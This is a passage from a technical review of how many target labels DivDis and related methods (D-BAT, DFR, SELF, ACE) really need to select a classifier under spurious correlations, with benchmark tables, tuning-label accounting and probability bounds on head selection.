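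The other baseline was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network on the source data as usual, then retrains only the last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. With 128 labels, each of the four groups supplies 32 images. LaBonte and colleagues explain that a network biased toward the background has usually learned something about birds as well, but gives it too little weight in the last layer. Retraining that layer can correct the weights without relearning the features.

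DFR used its labels more efficiently than ordinary training did, but Lee and colleagues found DivDis more efficient than both. DivDis kept this advantage even when the images to label were chosen at random, so the advantage did not depend on finding the most informative images.

The comparison favours the baselines in one respect. To add only minority images, or to build a set with equal groups, someone has to know what the spurious feature is and record it for each image. DivDis needs only the ordinary label, such as "landbird" or "waterbird", for the images it selects.

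In another respect, the comparison favours DivDis, which also learns from the unlabelled pool before it receives any labels. For Waterbirds-CC, that pool has 1,199 images, and both baselines use only the N that are labelled.

DFR needs more labels than DivDis because it uses them to set thousands of weights, whereas DivDis uses them only to choose between two finished classifiers. DFR can keep improving as labels are added, but DivDis can never outperform the better of those two classifiers.

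DFR also had less data than usual. According to LaBonte and colleagues, the original version uses half of the validation set for retraining and the other half for tuning. For retraining, it keeps every image from the smallest group, cuts the other groups to the same size, and averages the results over ten random draws. On Waterbirds, each draw has about 66 images per group, or roughly 265 in total, which is about twice the largest number in the sweep. DFR reached 91.1% on the worst group of the original Waterbirds with that much data and with minority examples in the source set.

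So the result matters to someone who has many unlabelled target images but can label only a few. It is weaker evidence that DivDis learns more from each label, because DivDis does most of its learning about the target without labels. A closer comparison would have trained DFR on the same disagreement points.

### D-BAT reports no label count

Pagliardini and colleagues do not report how many labels D-BAT needs for selection. They always use a whole labelled validation set and never test a smaller one. They also report no results on CelebA or MultiNLI.

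On Waterbirds, the chosen D-BAT model had an average test accuracy of 88.7%, against 86.0% for ordinary training. Combining the two models' predictions gave 87.5%, against 85.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. These figures are for the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete, so they are not comparable with the DivDis result of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. The averages can also hide poor accuracy on waterbirds on land, which make up only 642 of the 5,794 test images.

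The validation set has 1,199 labelled images, which is 75 times the DivDis budget of 16. Pagliardini and colleagues used it both to choose a model and to tune the weight on disagreement. They may not have needed all of it to choose a model, but 16 random labels would probably have been too few. If D-BAT's first model was about as accurate as the ordinary baseline, the two candidates differed by less than three percentage points. With 16 labels, getting one more image right or wrong changes a model's measured accuracy by more than six points.

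On MNIST-CIFAR, where the correlation is complete, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy and ordinary training reached 50.0%. D-BAT's result is close to the DivDis result of just over 75%, but it again comes without a label count. D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0% when the pool contained other CIFAR-10 categories instead of cars and trucks.

### Later results on the same datasets

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* includes new runs of DivDis and D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC but does not measure how many labels it takes to pick a classifier. For DivDis, it uses oracle selection, reporting the head that does better on the full set of test labels. For D-BAT, it reports the second model.

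With ResNet-50, the image network used in the original papers, DivDis reached 70.5% on the worst group and D-BAT 67.7%. Both again improved greatly on ordinary training, which reached 30.1%, but the DivDis figure is 12 points below the original 82.4%.

The shortfall must come from the data or the training rather than from selection, since an oracle never chooses a worse head than someone using 16 labels would. The new runs didn't use data augmentation (randomly altering the training images), which DivDis uses by default. They also used the standard release of Waterbirds, whereas Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the dataset from scratch. Either change could matter, and the paper doesn't test them separately.

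The same paper reports a D-BAT result for a task it calls CelebA-CC, but this task uses hair colour and gender, so it matches none of the four DivDis versions. When gender agreed with the label on half of the pool, average accuracy was 82.8% for D-BAT and 86.1% for a version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence. The paper gives no worst-group accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how either method did on blond men, the rarest combination.

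LaBonte and colleagues report using as few as 20 labels, but to adjust a classifier rather than to choose one. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), compares a fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in the same training run. They label held-out examples on which the two disagree, then use these examples to adjust the last layer.

SELF reached 93.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. The first two results are well above those of DivDis on the original datasets, 85.6% and 55.0%. LaBonte and colleagues also used a small set of group labels to choose their settings, so they used more than 20 labels in total. They did not test the completely correlated versions of the datasets, where an early copy of the network might rely on the same spurious feature as the final one, so that their predictions would rarely differ.

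The SELF results make the comparison between 4 and 128 labels look less decisive. Retraining a last layer can work with far fewer than 128 labels if the labeled points are ones on which models disagree, at least when the source data contain some minority examples.

### The counts side by side

The table below collects these results. "Rerun" marks the later runs from *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Accuracy is for the worst group unless marked as an average. The DivDis figures for the original Waterbirds and CelebA come from tuning for worst-group accuracy.

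| Task | Method | Heads | Selection labels | How the labels were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | DivDis | 2 | 1 | Active | Shown only as a curve |
| MNIST-CIFAR | DivDis | 2 | 1 | Active | Over 75% (average) |
| MNIST-CIFAR | DivDis | 2 | About 32 | Random | Same head as with active querying |
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 85.6% |
| CelebA | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 55.0% |
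| Waterbirds-CC | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | DivDis | 2 | 16 | Active | 71.5% |
| Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC | DivDis | 2 | 4 to 128 | Active and random | Shown only as curves |
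| Waterbirds | D-BAT | 2 | No count; validation set of 1,199 | Whole set | 88.7% (average) |
| MNIST-CIFAR | D-BAT | 2 | No count | Whole validation set | 73.3% (average) |
| Waterbirds-CC | DivDis, rerun | 2 | No count | Oracle selection | 70.5% |
| Waterbirds-CC | D-BAT, rerun | 2 | None | Second model reported | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | One network and an earlier copy | None; 20 or more for finetuning | Disagreement points | 93.0% |
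| CelebA | SELF | One network and an earlier copy | None; 20 or more for finetuning | Disagreement points | 83.9% |
| MultiNLI | SELF | One network and an earlier copy | None; 20 or more for finetuning | Disagreement points | 70.7% |

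## Labels spent outside the reported count

Most DivDis experiments use 16 labels to choose between two trained heads. Before that, someone has to set the weights in the loss, pick a network, decide when to stop training and collect a target pool. Target labels can guide all of these decisions, but the DivDis counts exclude these tuning labels.

Tuning also takes more labels than selection. Actively queried labels can rank two heads from the same training run, because the heads disagree on the queried images. These labels are much less useful for ranking different runs, since each run has its own disagreement points, and accuracy on those points doesn't reliably indicate accuracy on the whole pool. A fair comparison of runs requires labels on random images. If a head is right on about 85% of the target images, an accuracy estimate from 16 random labels has a typical error of nine percentage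 points. With 1,199 labels, the size of the Waterbirds validation set, that error falls to one point.

### Tuning DivDis

DivDis has two weights to set, λ₁ for mutual information and λ₂ for the regulariser. On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for λ₁ and 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for λ₂, which makes 16 combinations. For each, they measured average accuracy on held-out source data and both average and worst-group accuracy on the target. Measuring source accuracy requires no target labels, but measuring average target accuracy requires the bird type for each image, and worst-group accuracy also requires the background.

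The three measures rose and fell together across the grid, and a similar grid for CelebA showed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues conclude that source accuracy alone is enough to tune DivDis. If that is right, the 16 selection labels could be the only target labels a user needs. Lee and colleagues add that querying labels gives DivDis no unfair advantage, because earlier methods such as JTT already use labelled target data for tuning.

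However, Lee and colleagues got their main results on the original Waterbirds and CelebA by tuning with target labels. Tuning for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered DivDis's worst-group accuracy by at most 4.6 points, while JTT's fell far more. This is good evidence that DivDis can be tuned without background labels, but both versions still used the ordinary target labels. The comparison does not include tuning on source data alone, and Lee and colleagues do not state how many held-out labels they used.

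It is also unclear whether source accuracy would work under complete correlation, since both grids use the original datasets. On the original Waterbirds, a classifier that relies only on the background gets 5% of source images wrong, so source accuracy partly reflects whether a head has learned to recognise birds. On Waterbirds-CC, the same classifier gets every source image right. Source accuracy could still rule out weights so large that the heads stop fitting the source labels, but not weights too small to separate the heads. With both weights at zero, DivDis reduces to ordinary training, which fails on this task.

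Lee and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weights for the completely correlated tasks. For MultiNLI-CC, λ₁ was a hundred times its usual value and λ₂ a hundredth. If the same weights work on most new tasks, tuning may require no labels. But a user whose task required a hundredfold change would need some way to find that out.

### Tuning D-BAT

On Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues tried six values of the disagreement weight α, from 1 down to 10⁻⁵, and chose 10⁻⁴ because it gave the highest validation accuracy averaged over the two models. Because α has no effect on D-BAT's first model, this amounts to choosing the value that gives the most accurate second model.

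The validation split closely resembles the test set. Pagliardini and colleagues used its 1,199 images without labels as the target pool, to make the models disagree, and with labels to set α and choose which model to keep. This is a legitimate way to measure accuracy because the test images were separate, but a user who copied the procedure would have to label a large sample from the new setting.

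Tuning labels do not always have to match the target this closely. For Camelyon17, the labelled validation images came from a different hospital than the test images. D-BAT still improved average accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the pool came from the test hospital. The best α in this setting was 10⁻⁶, the smallest value tried, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

### Choosing a network and when to stop

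Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier saved version of the network, based on results on held-out data. It matters for DivDis because the heads start out similar and only separate later, so stopping too soon could leave two copies of the same classifier.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* selected models by validation accuracy. For DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, the search covered three disagreement weights. For D-BAT, it covered two weights and two training lengths, 30 and 100 passes through the data.

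The choice of network strongly affected accuracy in those experiments. The best of ten combinations of architecture and pretraining gave DivDis 70.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, and the second best gave 49.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not reliably predict which networks would do well, so a user might need target labels to compare them. The best combination for both DivDis and D-BAT was a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, which the original papers also used. Their results therefore leave out any labels needed to find a good network, and the accuracy lost by starting with a bad one.

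### Oracle selection

Some studies skip selection and use an oracle, reporting whichever head does best on the full set of test labels. On Waterbirds, that requires labels for 5,794 images.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* assumes an oracle because selection can't recover a classifier that training failed to produce. When Daniels and colleagues compare their method, ACE, with DivDis and D-BAT, they also use test labels to decide which head to treat as the intended classifier and which as the spurious one, then combine the two accuracies. In a task with four competing features, Lee and colleagues similarly report the highest accuracy any head achieved on each feature.

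Oracle selection is a sensible way to study training because the results do not depend on which few images someone labeled. With two heads and thousands of test images, choosing the better head on the test set should inflate its accuracy very little. But these results measure the quality of the heads, not the number of labels needed to choose between them.

### Tuning without target labels

Daniels and colleagues argue that earlier methods have no sound way to tune without target labels, and that using those labels violates the assumption that the target data are unlabelled. They also expect tuning on source accuracy instead to fail under complete correlation.

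Their alternative is based on how ACE trains its heads. ACE encourages disagreement only on the part of the pool where the heads already disagree most, and the user sets the size of this part by assuming a lower bound on the disagreement rate. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects about a tenth of the pool and trains the heads to be more confident in their conflicting predictions there.

To compare models, Daniels and colleagues calculate

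total validation loss = source loss + disagreement loss,

using held-out source data and held-out images from the unlabelled target. The disagreement loss always has a weight of 1 in this sum, even if training used a different weight. Otherwise, a model could get a better score simply because its disagreement loss counted for less.

They then checked how well this loss and source loss alone each tracked test error on five completely correlated datasets, with three training runs for each configuration.

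| Method | Total validation loss and test error | Source loss and test error |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Almost perfectly correlated | Negatively correlated |
| DivDis | Depends on the disagreement rate | Roughly uncorrelated |
| D-BAT | Depends on the disagreement rate | Strongly correlated |

The DivDis result for source loss is evidence against the claim that source data are enough for tuning, at least when the intended and spurious features are completely correlated, but it does not test that claim directly. Daniels and colleagues left out their toy dataset because it involved no early stopping, which suggests that their correlations mainly compare saved versions of a network rather than different loss weights. Their test error also covers both the intended and the spurious feature, whereas Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the intended one.

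Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the total validation loss works less well for D-BAT. D-BAT's loss rewards disagreement on every target image, which is rarely correct, so the best weight is usually well below 1. Tuning without target labels gave a weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds-CC, 1,500 times the value that Pagliardini and colleagues chose with labels on the original Waterbirds.

When Daniels and colleagues reused their settings on the original Waterbirds, D-BAT averaged only 60.2% accuracy, with large variation between runs. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7%. Ordinary training was about as accurate in both papers (84.7% and 86.0%), so the larger weight is a likely cause of D-BAT's drop, although the optimiser and training length also differed.

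ACE also uses some target information, to set its lower bound on the disagreement rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that does not raise the validation loss by more than a threshold. They set that threshold using the true disagreement rates and test results, and describe it as ad hoc. If the same threshold works on new datasets, ACE could be tuned without target labels, but they leave testing this to future work.

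### When the labeller is an answer file

The datasets in these experiments are already labeled, so when DivDis selects an image, a program looks up its label instead of asking a person. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) examines this practice in language research. Active learning refers to methods that choose which examples a person should label.

They object that a simulation treats every label as equally easy to provide, whereas examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. This might not matter much on Waterbirds if the heads disagree because a gull is standing in a forest, since a person could still recognise the gull. But heads can also disagree because a bird is tiny or partly hidden, and the DivDis score does not distinguish these cases. In CelebA-CC-2, the label is whether a face is "attractive", so two people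 could reasonably give different answers.

The answer file also follows the same labelling conventions as the test set, because both come from the same dataset. If the file lists a landbird species as a waterbird, a head that repeats the mistake gets credit during both selection and testing. A birdwatcher's correct label for the same image would count against that head.

Margatina and Aletras also point out that existing labels can influence how researchers design an experiment, even when they treat the data as unlabelled. For example, Lee and colleagues sampled the pool for their chest X-ray experiment so that images with and without a drain were equally common. DivDis wasn't given the drain labels, but the researchers needed them to build the pool. A hospital without those labels would have to inspect the images or accept whatever proportions it had.

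Some of the problems with simulated active learning do not apply to DivDis. In ordinary active learning, the model trains on each new batch of labels, and training can fail when there are few labels. DivDis finishes training before any labels are requested. Margatina and Aletras also suggest that results on existing datasets might be a lower bound on how well active learning works with real data, so simulation does not necessarily overstate how well these methods work.

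### The full count for one Waterbirds run

The table below shows how much target data a DivDis run on the original Waterbirds uses under three ways of tuning. Lee and colleagues do not give the number of tuning labels, so we assume they used at most the whole validation split ("up to 1,199"). We take the pool size from Waterbirds-CC, assuming they used the same pool for both.

| | Tuned on source accuracy | Tuned on average target accuracy | Tuned on worst-group accuracy |
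|---|---|---|---|
| Selection labels | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Bird labels for tuning | 0 | Up to 1,199 | Up to 1,199 |
| Background labels for tuning | 0 | 0 | Up to 1,199 |
| Images in the unlabelled pool | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| Worst-group accuracy | Shown only in a grid | 81.0% | 85.6% |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some images more than once. The 16 selection images come from the pool, which is the validation split. If tuning uses the whole split, the selection labels add nothing to the total. The largest possible total is then 1,199 bird labels and 1,199 background labels, or 2,398 labels on 1,199 images, about 150 times the reported count. All three versions also need the 4,795 labelled source images.

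A user who had labelled the whole validation split could use those labels to retrain a network's last layer, as DFR does, instead of only tuning DivDis and choosing between its heads.

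## How many labels it takes to tell two heads apart

Basic probability explains why one or 16 labels can be enough to choose between two heads, and when they won't be. The calculations below are our own, except where we name a source.

### Disagreement points as votes

When there are two heads, two possible labels and no labelling errors, the only images that help rank the heads are those on which they disagree, called disagreement points. Each label on a disagreement point counts as a vote for the head that classified that image correctly.

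Let p be the share of disagreement points on which the better head is right. A person labels m of these points, drawn at random, and the head with more votes wins. When m is odd, the chance of choosing the worse head is

P(wrong choice) = Σ_{k > m/2} C(m, k) (1 − p)^k p^(m − k),

where k is the number of votes for the worse head and C(m, k) is the number of ways in which k of the m votes can go to it. For p = 0.9 and m = 5, the worse head needs three, four or five votes, which gives

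10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The same formula gives these chances of a wrong choice:

| Share of disagreement points the better head gets right | 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% | Under 0.01% |
| 75% | 25% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

If the intended head is right on 90% of the examples where the two heads disagree, five labels from those examples are more than enough to identify it. If it is right on only 60%, choosing with 15 labels still gives the wrong head about one time in five, and getting that error rate below 5% takes about 67 labels.

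Most DivDis experiments used 16 labels, which allows a tie. If a coin toss breaks ties, the sixteenth label doesn't change the error rate. It can affect the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, which helps exactly as often as it hurts.

The accuracy gap Δ is the difference in target accuracy between the best head and the second best. If two heads disagree on a share r of the pool, the whole gap comes from that share:

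Δ = r [ p − (1 − p) ] = r (2p − 1).

On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.6% for the chosen head. Suppose that head is equally accurate on every background and the other head uses only the background. The two then disagree on half of the pool, and p is 0.876. With one label, you would pick the wrong head 12% of the time, with four labels 4% of the time, and with 16 labels about once in 6,000 tries. So it isn't surprising that DivDis did well with four labels, the fewest they tried on this task.

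With three or more classes, as in MultiNLI, two heads can disagree on an example and both be wrong. Labelling such an example doesn't help choose between them, so telling them apart takes more labels.

### Labels drawn from the whole pool

Random querying labels some images on which the two heads agree, and those labels don't help choose between them. If the heads disagree on a fraction r of images, the chance that m random labels include no disagreement is (1 − r)^m, and in that case the choice is random.

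| Share of the pool on which the heads disagree | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one disagreement point | Labels needed, on average, to collect 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,500 |

Active querying avoids this problem because finding the disagreements takes only predictions, but the pool has to contain enough of them. At r = 0.01, a pool of 1,199 images, like the one for Waterbirds-CC, has about 12 disagreement points, so at least four of 16 labels would be wasted on images where the heads agree.

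These formulas also fit the MNIST-CIFAR result, where random querying took about 32 labels. The better head was right on roughly 75% of target images and a digit classifier on 50%, so the accuracy gap was about 0.25 and the heads should have disagreed on about half of the pool. With 32 random labels, the chance of choosing the wrong head is about 2%.

One active label was also enough on this task, although at p = 0.75, choosing a head from one label on a random disagreement point gives the wrong one a quarter of the time.

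### Proposition 1 and its proof

Lee and colleagues give a general bound for any number of heads. Let l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_N be the true error rates of N heads on the target, so that Δ = l₂ − l₁. Their Proposition 1 states that

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

independent labels from the target are enough to select the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithms are natural.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to fall from its expected value. Each label shows whether a head was wrong (1) or right (0). If l̂ is the head's measured error rate over m labels, then for any ε > 0,

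P( |l̂ − l| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

If ε is half the gap, Δ/2, the right side becomes 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). The chance that at least one of the N measurements is off by Δ/2 or more is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2).

If no measurement is off by Δ/2 or more, the best head's measured error is below l₁ + Δ/2. Every other head's measured error is above l₂ − Δ/2, which is the same number, so the best head has the lowest measured error and is selected. Selection can fail only if some measurement is off by at least Δ/2, so the chance of failure is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

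The published proof describes failure as a "superset" of the event that some measurement is far off. The word should be "subset", since a measurement can be far off without changing the winner. This looks like a slip in wording, and the formula is still correct.

For δ = 0.05, rounding up gives:

| Accuracy gap Δ | 2 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 1,570 |

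Going from two heads to 64 raises the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8, because N, the number of heads, appears inside a logarithm. Shrinking the gap from 0.8 to 0.1 raises it by a factor of 64, because the number of labels is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

But adding heads can also shrink the accuracy gap between the best two. If 64 heads had accuracies spread evenly from 50% to 90%, the best two would differ by only 0.6 points, and the formula would require almost 390,000 labels.

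### What the bound leaves out

Proposition 1 assumes independent labels from the target distribution, so it applies to random querying but not to active querying, which most DivDis experiments use to choose 16 images with high disagreement scores for labeling.

The bound also overstates how many labels are needed. It requires nine even when one head is always right and the other always wrong, a case where one label is enough. In the MNIST-CIFAR example, with a gap of 0.25, it requires 141, about four times the number that worked.

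Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, bounds the chance of choosing the worse of two classifiers using m labels drawn at random from the points where they disagree. This chance is at most exp(−mg²/2), where g is the difference between their error rates on those points. In the notation above, g = 2p − 1 = Δ/r. Since g is never smaller than Δ, Nowak sees a clear advantage in sampling only where the classifiers disagree.

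These bounds exaggerate the advantage of sampling only from the disagreement points, however, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how little the measured difference varies when the heads usually agree. If r = 0.1 and p = 0.9, then Δ = 0.08. For a 5% chance of error, the bounds give 10 labels from the disagreement points and 937 from the whole pool, but the numbers actually needed are about three and 40. The saving is closer to a factor of 1/r than 1/r².

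The number of labels Proposition 1 gives also doesn't depend on the best head's accuracy. It is 36 whether the two heads have accuracies of 100% and 50% or 55% and 5%.

### When the second-best head is good enough

As the accuracy gap between two heads shrinks, it takes more labels to tell them apart, but choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by less. Since Δ = r(2p − 1), the gap can't exceed r, the rate at which the heads disagree. If two heads disagree on 1% of the pool, it may take hundreds of random labels to find a single disagreement, but choosing the worse head lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

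The average accuracy lost to selection errors is the accuracy gap between the heads multiplied by the chance of choosing the wrong one. Suppose the heads disagree on half of the pool and a person labels 15 of those images. At p = 0.6, the gap is 10 points and the chance of error is 21%, so the average loss is about two points. This is close to the maximum for this setup, because errors become rarer as p rises and the gap shrinks as p falls.

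The proof of Proposition 1 also works with a tolerance in place of the gap. To find a head within ε of the best,

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / ε²

random labels are enough, however close together the heads are. For 64 heads and a tolerance of 10 points, that is 1,570 labels.

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, tested a method for choosing among pretrained classifiers on 18 collections with more than 1,500 models in total. The label savings depended on how close the chosen model had to come to the best model's accuracy. On SST-2, a language task, the method needed 93% fewer labels than the best competing method to get within 0.1 points, but only 8% fewer to get within one point. On QQP, another language task, it needed 73% fewer labels at the tighter tolerance but 12% more at the looser one. So on these tasks, the large savings came mostly from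 separating models that were almost equally good.

A small number of labels can also be enough to choose among many models if a near-best one is acceptable. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested their method, CODA, on 26 tasks with between 9 and 240 models each. CODA starts from the models' consensus and updates its estimate of which model is best after each label. On over half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best, and on over 80% it needed fewer than 100.

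However, a head with near-best average accuracy can be far from the best on the worst group. Suppose 5% of the birds in a pool appear against the wrong background. A bird head that is 93% accurate in every group is two points worse on average than a head that uses only the background. The background head would be correct on about 59% of the points where the two disagree, so more labels would make it more likely to be chosen.

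### Wrong labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the image and of the other labels. A vote then goes to the better head with probability

p′ = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + p(1 − 2η).

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, p′ is 0.82. Choosing with five labels now gives the wrong head 4.4% of the time instead of 0.9%, and it takes 11 labels to bring the error back below 1%. With a single label, even a perfect head is rejected whenever that label is wrong.

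The same correction works for Proposition 1. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) shows that a rule with true error rate l disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)l. Noise therefore shrinks every gap by a factor of 1 − 2η and multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². For two heads with a gap of 0.5, 10% noise raises the bound from 36 labels to 55, and 30% noise raises it to 220. At 50% noise the labels carry no information, but at any lower rate, Angluin and Laird prove that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements still works, given enough labels.

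Labeling errors that follow a pattern can be much worse than random ones. If 5% of a pool's labels are wrong at random, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09. If those errors all fall on images where the better head is right and the other is wrong, the gap shrinks by twice the error rate, to zero, and no number of labels can identify the better head.

The labels that active querying requests can also have a higher error rate than the pool as a whole. If 1% of all labels are wrong and the heads disagree on 2% of images, up to half of the labels on those images could be wrong. This could happen if the heads disagree mostly on images that people also find difficult.

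### More than two heads

If one of N heads is always right and every label is correct, each label rules out every head that predicted something else. Ideally, each label removes half of the remaining heads, so log₂ N labels are enough, which is six labels for 64 heads.

In the worst case, each label removes only one head. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* gives an example that applies directly to ensembles. Suppose one head calls every bird in the pool a landbird, and each of 63 others does the same except for a different bird. If the first head is right, each label rules out at most one of the others, so confirming it takes 63 labels.

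Nowak studies generalised binary search, which always queries the point that splits the remaining classifiers most evenly. To pick one of N classifiers, it needs about log₂ N queries in favourable cases and up to about N in the worst. Questions about groups of images would help in the worst cases. Questions such as "Is there a waterbird anywhere in this half of the images?" would settle Dasgupta's example in about six answers, although each answer might require looking through many images.

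Dasgupta also proves that if each of the N classifiers is equally likely to be right, the expected number of labels from always choosing the most even split is at most 4 ln N times the minimum. This guarantee is weak for 64 heads, where the factor is almost 17.

The toy problem shows that the order of queries matters. In the version with 20 heads, the boundaries are straight lines, and any line that fits all the source data must pass very close to the centre of the square. The lines fan out across the top-right quarter. If exactly one of the 20 heads is correct, labelling a point there between the tenth and eleventh lines rules out ten heads. Labelling a point in the middle of the remaining lines rules out five more, and repeating this finds the correct head with at most five labels.

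The DivDis selection rule would not do this reliably, because it ranks all points once and takes the top m. If the heads are confident, the highest-scoring points all lie between the tenth and eleventh lines, or directly opposite them in the bottom-left quarter. Each of these points splits the heads into the same two sets of ten. If the pool has at least 16 such points, 16 labels would leave the same ten heads tied as one label would. Updating the ranking after each label would avoid this. The problem doesn't arise with only two heads, because every point they disagree on separates them.

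Eliminating a head after one wrong answer is risky when no head is perfect. A head that is right on 90% of queried points has a 53% chance of getting through six queries without being eliminated. Huang, Li and Tang, in *Active Learning for Multiple Target Models*, describe the standard distinction between the realizable case, in which the correct rule is among the candidates, and the agnostic case, in which it may not be. DivDis counts correct answers instead of eliminating heads, so a head can make a mistake and still be selected.

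Nowak proposes a safeguard for the agnostic case. It uses one third of the labels for binary search and one third for random points, and selects one classifier from each. It then chooses between the two classifiers by using the last third to label random points on which they disagree. With n labels, the expected error is at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two. For 48 labels, this bound is 25 percentage points, so the guarantee only becomes useful with more labels.

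Label noise raises the count for binary search too. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) uses the quantity 1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η), which is the most information, in bits, that a yes-or-no answer with error rate η can carry. At η = 0.1 the limit is 0.53 bits, so finding one of 64 heads takes at least about 11 queries instead of six.

Methods that guarantee a low error rate need more labels. Repeating each of the six queries until the majority answer is reliable takes 180 labels by Nowak's bound, or 30 per query, for a 5% chance of error. Nowak's alternative keeps every head and adjusts the heads' weights after each answer, which lowers the bound to 72 in favourable cases such as straight boundaries. Repetition also requires each new answer to be an independent attempt, so looking up the same label 30 times in an answer file would not make it more reliable.

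*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) credits a 1994 paper by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner with the idea of requesting labels only where the remaining candidates disagree. Methods based on this idea generally start with a large class of possible classifiers and narrow it down as labels arrive. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes the task as easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of examples, because the search can focus on those examples. DivDis starts with a few trained classifiers, so it has far fewer candidates to eliminate.

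### When the highest-scoring images are unrepresentative

The voting formula assumes that a person labels random disagreement points, but DivDis takes the points with the highest scores. The better head may win more or less often on these points than on disagreements in general.

Suppose two heads disagree on 600 images in a pool of 1,199. Head A is right on 120 of them, all showing gulls in a forest, and head B is right on the other 480, so head B is 30 percentage points more accurate on the whole pool. If the gulls have the 120 highest scores, head A wins all 16 votes. If more labels were added in order of score, head B would take the lead only at the 241st label.

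Kay and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern. One of their baselines, uncertainty sampling, repeatedly labels the example on which the candidate models disagree most, as measured by the entropy of their average prediction. They scored each method by summing the accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best one over the first 100 labels. By our count, uncertainty sampling did worse than random labelling on 14 of the 26 tasks.

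On one task, which moved from clip art to sketches, uncertainty sampling did much worse than random labelling, scoring 924.8 against 247.2 (lower is better). On PACS, another image task, it did much better, scoring 6.9 against 216.6. These tasks had many candidates instead of two, so redundant queries may also have contributed to the poor scores.

Okanovic and colleagues found uncertainty sampling to be one of the strongest baselines on most of their datasets, but it did badly on Drift, where the new data differ greatly from the training data. They repeated each selection many times and measured the accuracy lost in the worst 5% of runs. At the largest budget in that comparison, this loss was at least 10 points for uncertainty sampling and zero for random labelling. Under this shift, their own method behaved almost like random sampling. The exception matters especially here because DivDis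 is meant for data that have shifted.

More careful selection methods can fail too. CODA did worse than random labelling on CivilComments, a toxic-comment task where the best model was 98% accurate on the common class and 54% on the rare one. Kay and colleagues attribute the failure to this bias combined with class imbalance.

With two heads, a simple precaution is to label random disagreement points instead of the highest-scoring ones. In the gull example, each label would then favor head B with probability 0.8, and 15 labels would pick the wrong head only about 0.4% of the time. This still avoids labeling images where the heads agree, and Nowak's bound applies to it. Lee and colleagues compared the highest-scoring points only with random points from the whole pool. On MNIST-CIFAR, both led to the same head, so the ranking does not seem to have made DivDis choose the wrong head there.

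## The two-explanation design of the benchmarks

The voting calculations assume that two heads often disagree, that a correct label always favours one of them, and that the favoured head is worth keeping. The benchmarks mostly meet these assumptions because Lee and colleagues gave them all the same basic design.

For an input x, let a(x) be the label that the intended feature predicts and b(x) the label that the spurious feature predicts. In the source data, both equal the true label. In the pool, they differ on a share r of the inputs. A low label count then rests on seven conditions:

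- No third feature accounts for the source labels. MNIST-CIFAR meets this condition because its images have only two halves, and Waterbirds-CC comes close. CelebA-CC does not, because many attributes of a face go together. A third explanation adds few selection labels if it has its own head, but with only two heads it can take the place of the intended feature.
- The labels are binary. Among the DivDis tasks with a reported count, only MultiNLI-CC has more than two labels. Two heads can then disagree and both be wrong. If that happens on a third of the disagreement points, collecting 15 useful votes takes about 23 labels.
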